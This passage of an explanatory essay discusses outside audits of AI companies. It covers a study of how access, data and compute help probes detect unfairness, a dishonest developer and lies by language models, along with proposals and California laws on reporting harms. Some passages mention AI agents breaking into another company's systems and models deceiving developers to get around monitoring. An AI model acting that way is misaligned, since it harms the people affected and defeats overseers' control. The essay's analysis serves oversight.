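The argument about OpenAI's terms assumes that more access produces a better audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by comparing access with two other things an auditor could ask for, more data and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to play the auditor, then varied three things:

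- how much of the audited model the probe could see, from its final answer to its internal layers
- how many questions the auditor could ask the model, or how many transcripts it could read
- how large the probe was, as a measure of the auditor's computing power

They ran every combination 64 times, on three different tasks.

The first task was to measure unfairness in 1,650 simple models that the researchers had trained. The probe had to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups of people. Asking more questions reduced the probe's error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while access to more of the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor with enough of the model's answers can calculate the gap without knowing how the model produced them.

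In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many answers it had, because each false answer was plausible by itself. Probes that saw the model's raw score and all its internal layers averaged about 0.7.

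The third task was to recognise lies by four large language models. Here an auditor could partly replace access with data.

| What the probe had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Almost all the benefit came from the first internal layer the probe had access to. A developer worried about its secrets might therefore agree to reveal one layer and refuse the others, without weakening the audit much. But probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on one model and 0.78 on another, so a rule based on the first model would give an auditor of the second too little access.

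The probes also did badly on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies but only 0.67 on new ones. In some cases, more data or access made them worse, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of the training examples. A detector that does well on a company's own test set could have the same problem when users express distress in new ways.

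Goyal and colleagues don't claim that these exchange rates apply to every audit. The first two tasks used tiny artificial models, and most of the lies in the third came from models instructed to lie. A human auditor with the same resources might also do better than their probes.

Estimating a harm rate is most like the first task. An auditor who wants to know what share of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal intent would need many users' conversations and people qualified to judge them. Seeing the model's internal layers would help very little. If the true rate is 0.15% and clinicians review the conversations of 10,000 random users, they should find about 15 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.25%. With 100,000 users, the interval would narrow to about 0.13% to 0.18%.

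In the study, an auditor gets more data by asking the model more questions. For a harm rate, the data are private conversations that only the developer has, so an auditor needs its help to get more. The second task is a reason for caution here too. If the developer picks the sample, an auditor who sees only that sample may be unable to tell that the developer has left something out. Choosing the sample would help this auditor more than seeing inside the model.

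### The Hugging Face inquiry

Goyal and colleagues also describe the restrictions on the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved in the breach. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Six days may be enough to read the records of one incident and check whether the company's account fits them, but it is much too short to find out whether similar incidents happened earlier without anyone noticing. The fixed list of questions makes this worse, because investigators often discover the most important question while answering another. OpenAI allowed the inquiry although no law required it to, and METR published the results in August.

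### From invitations to rights

Companies invited all of these assessors, and GovAI wants future invitations to come on more generous terms. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating a dispute. The assessments should cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. Harm to users isn't on this minimum list, presumably because outsiders can study a released product without being embedded, although they mostly can't measure the share of users in distress that way.

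*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors spend limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. A report like Transluce's would probably belong near the bottom of this scale, though that is not a criticism of Transluce.

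The paper's many co-authors include Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who examined Allan Brooks's conversations, and Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory. They also include METR's president, Chris Painter, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo, whose organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. Many of the people who know enough to design an audit system would also work in it, so this conflict of interest is hard to avoid.

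Evaluators have also begun to set conditions for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, lists minimum conditions for outside evaluations, on matters such as access, independence and transparency. The standard can't force a company to give evaluators access, but Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If others do the same, readers will be able to compare assessments. If every evaluator asks for the same minimum, a company that wants a respected evaluator's name on a report may also find it harder to insist on bad terms.

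Only a law could stop a company from refusing access. The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require audits of companies that build the most advanced AI models. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January. In the EU, approved researchers can already apply for a platform's internal data, though it is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers.

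A law that required audits but let each company choose its auditor and define the harms could end up certifying companies under the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. For harm rates, the rules might let the auditor select a random sample of conversations, with a set minimum size, and examine it in a secure system.

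### What California makes companies report

California passed two laws in 2025 that require AI companies to report some harms, but neither would produce a rate like OpenAI's. The first, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission | It results in death or bodily injury |
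| The developer loses control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | It results in harm |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | It shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk means that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Drug companies have the same 15-day deadline for reporting serious and unexpected side effects.

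According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported under this law, although AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The breach evidently caused no deaths or injuries. Suicides linked to chatbots would usually fall outside the law for different reasons. A chatbot that gives a suicidal person a terrible answer is not obviously out of its developer's control, and 60 deaths after 60 separate conversations would not count as a single incident. Drug regulators, by contrast, consider one patient's hospitalization serious enough to report.

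SB 53 requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish information about their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an outside audit, so a company could comply by stating that no outside evaluators were involved.

The second law, SB 243, is about companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that it probably covers ChatGPT. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring users to a crisis service, and must publish details of it. From July 2027, they must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on their procedures and the number of times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The office will publish the data.

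A yearly deadline prevents a company from reporting only when its figures look good, which was one of Adler's worries about OpenAI. But the number of referrals depends on the company's detector as much as on its users. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis. One company detects 80% of them and makes 8,000 referrals, while the other detects 20% and makes 2,000. The second company's chatbot would look four times safer in the published data only because its detector misses more users.

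The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but lets them choose the methods. Before the bill passed, legislators removed a requirement that companies report how often their chatbots brought up suicide unprompted. Those reports would have been more informative about the product, because developers can change how their chatbots behave. Legislators also dropped a requirement for regular outside audits.

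California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 1119, also called Adam's law, on children's safety and companion chatbots. Goyal and colleagues cite it as part of a wider movement towards mandatory audits and related assessments.

Outsiders could make the referral counts more useful without seeing anyone's conversations. Testers could set up accounts for invented users, as Common Sense Media did to check OpenAI's alerts to parents, and estimate how often each chatbot refers a suicidal user to a crisis service. If they found the second company in the example detected 20% of cases, anyone could divide its 2,000 referrals by 0.2 to recover the figure of 10,000 people. The estimate would be rough, since invented messages may be easier to recognise than real ones and some real referrals will be false alarms or repeats. It would still be much closer to the truth than the published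 count.
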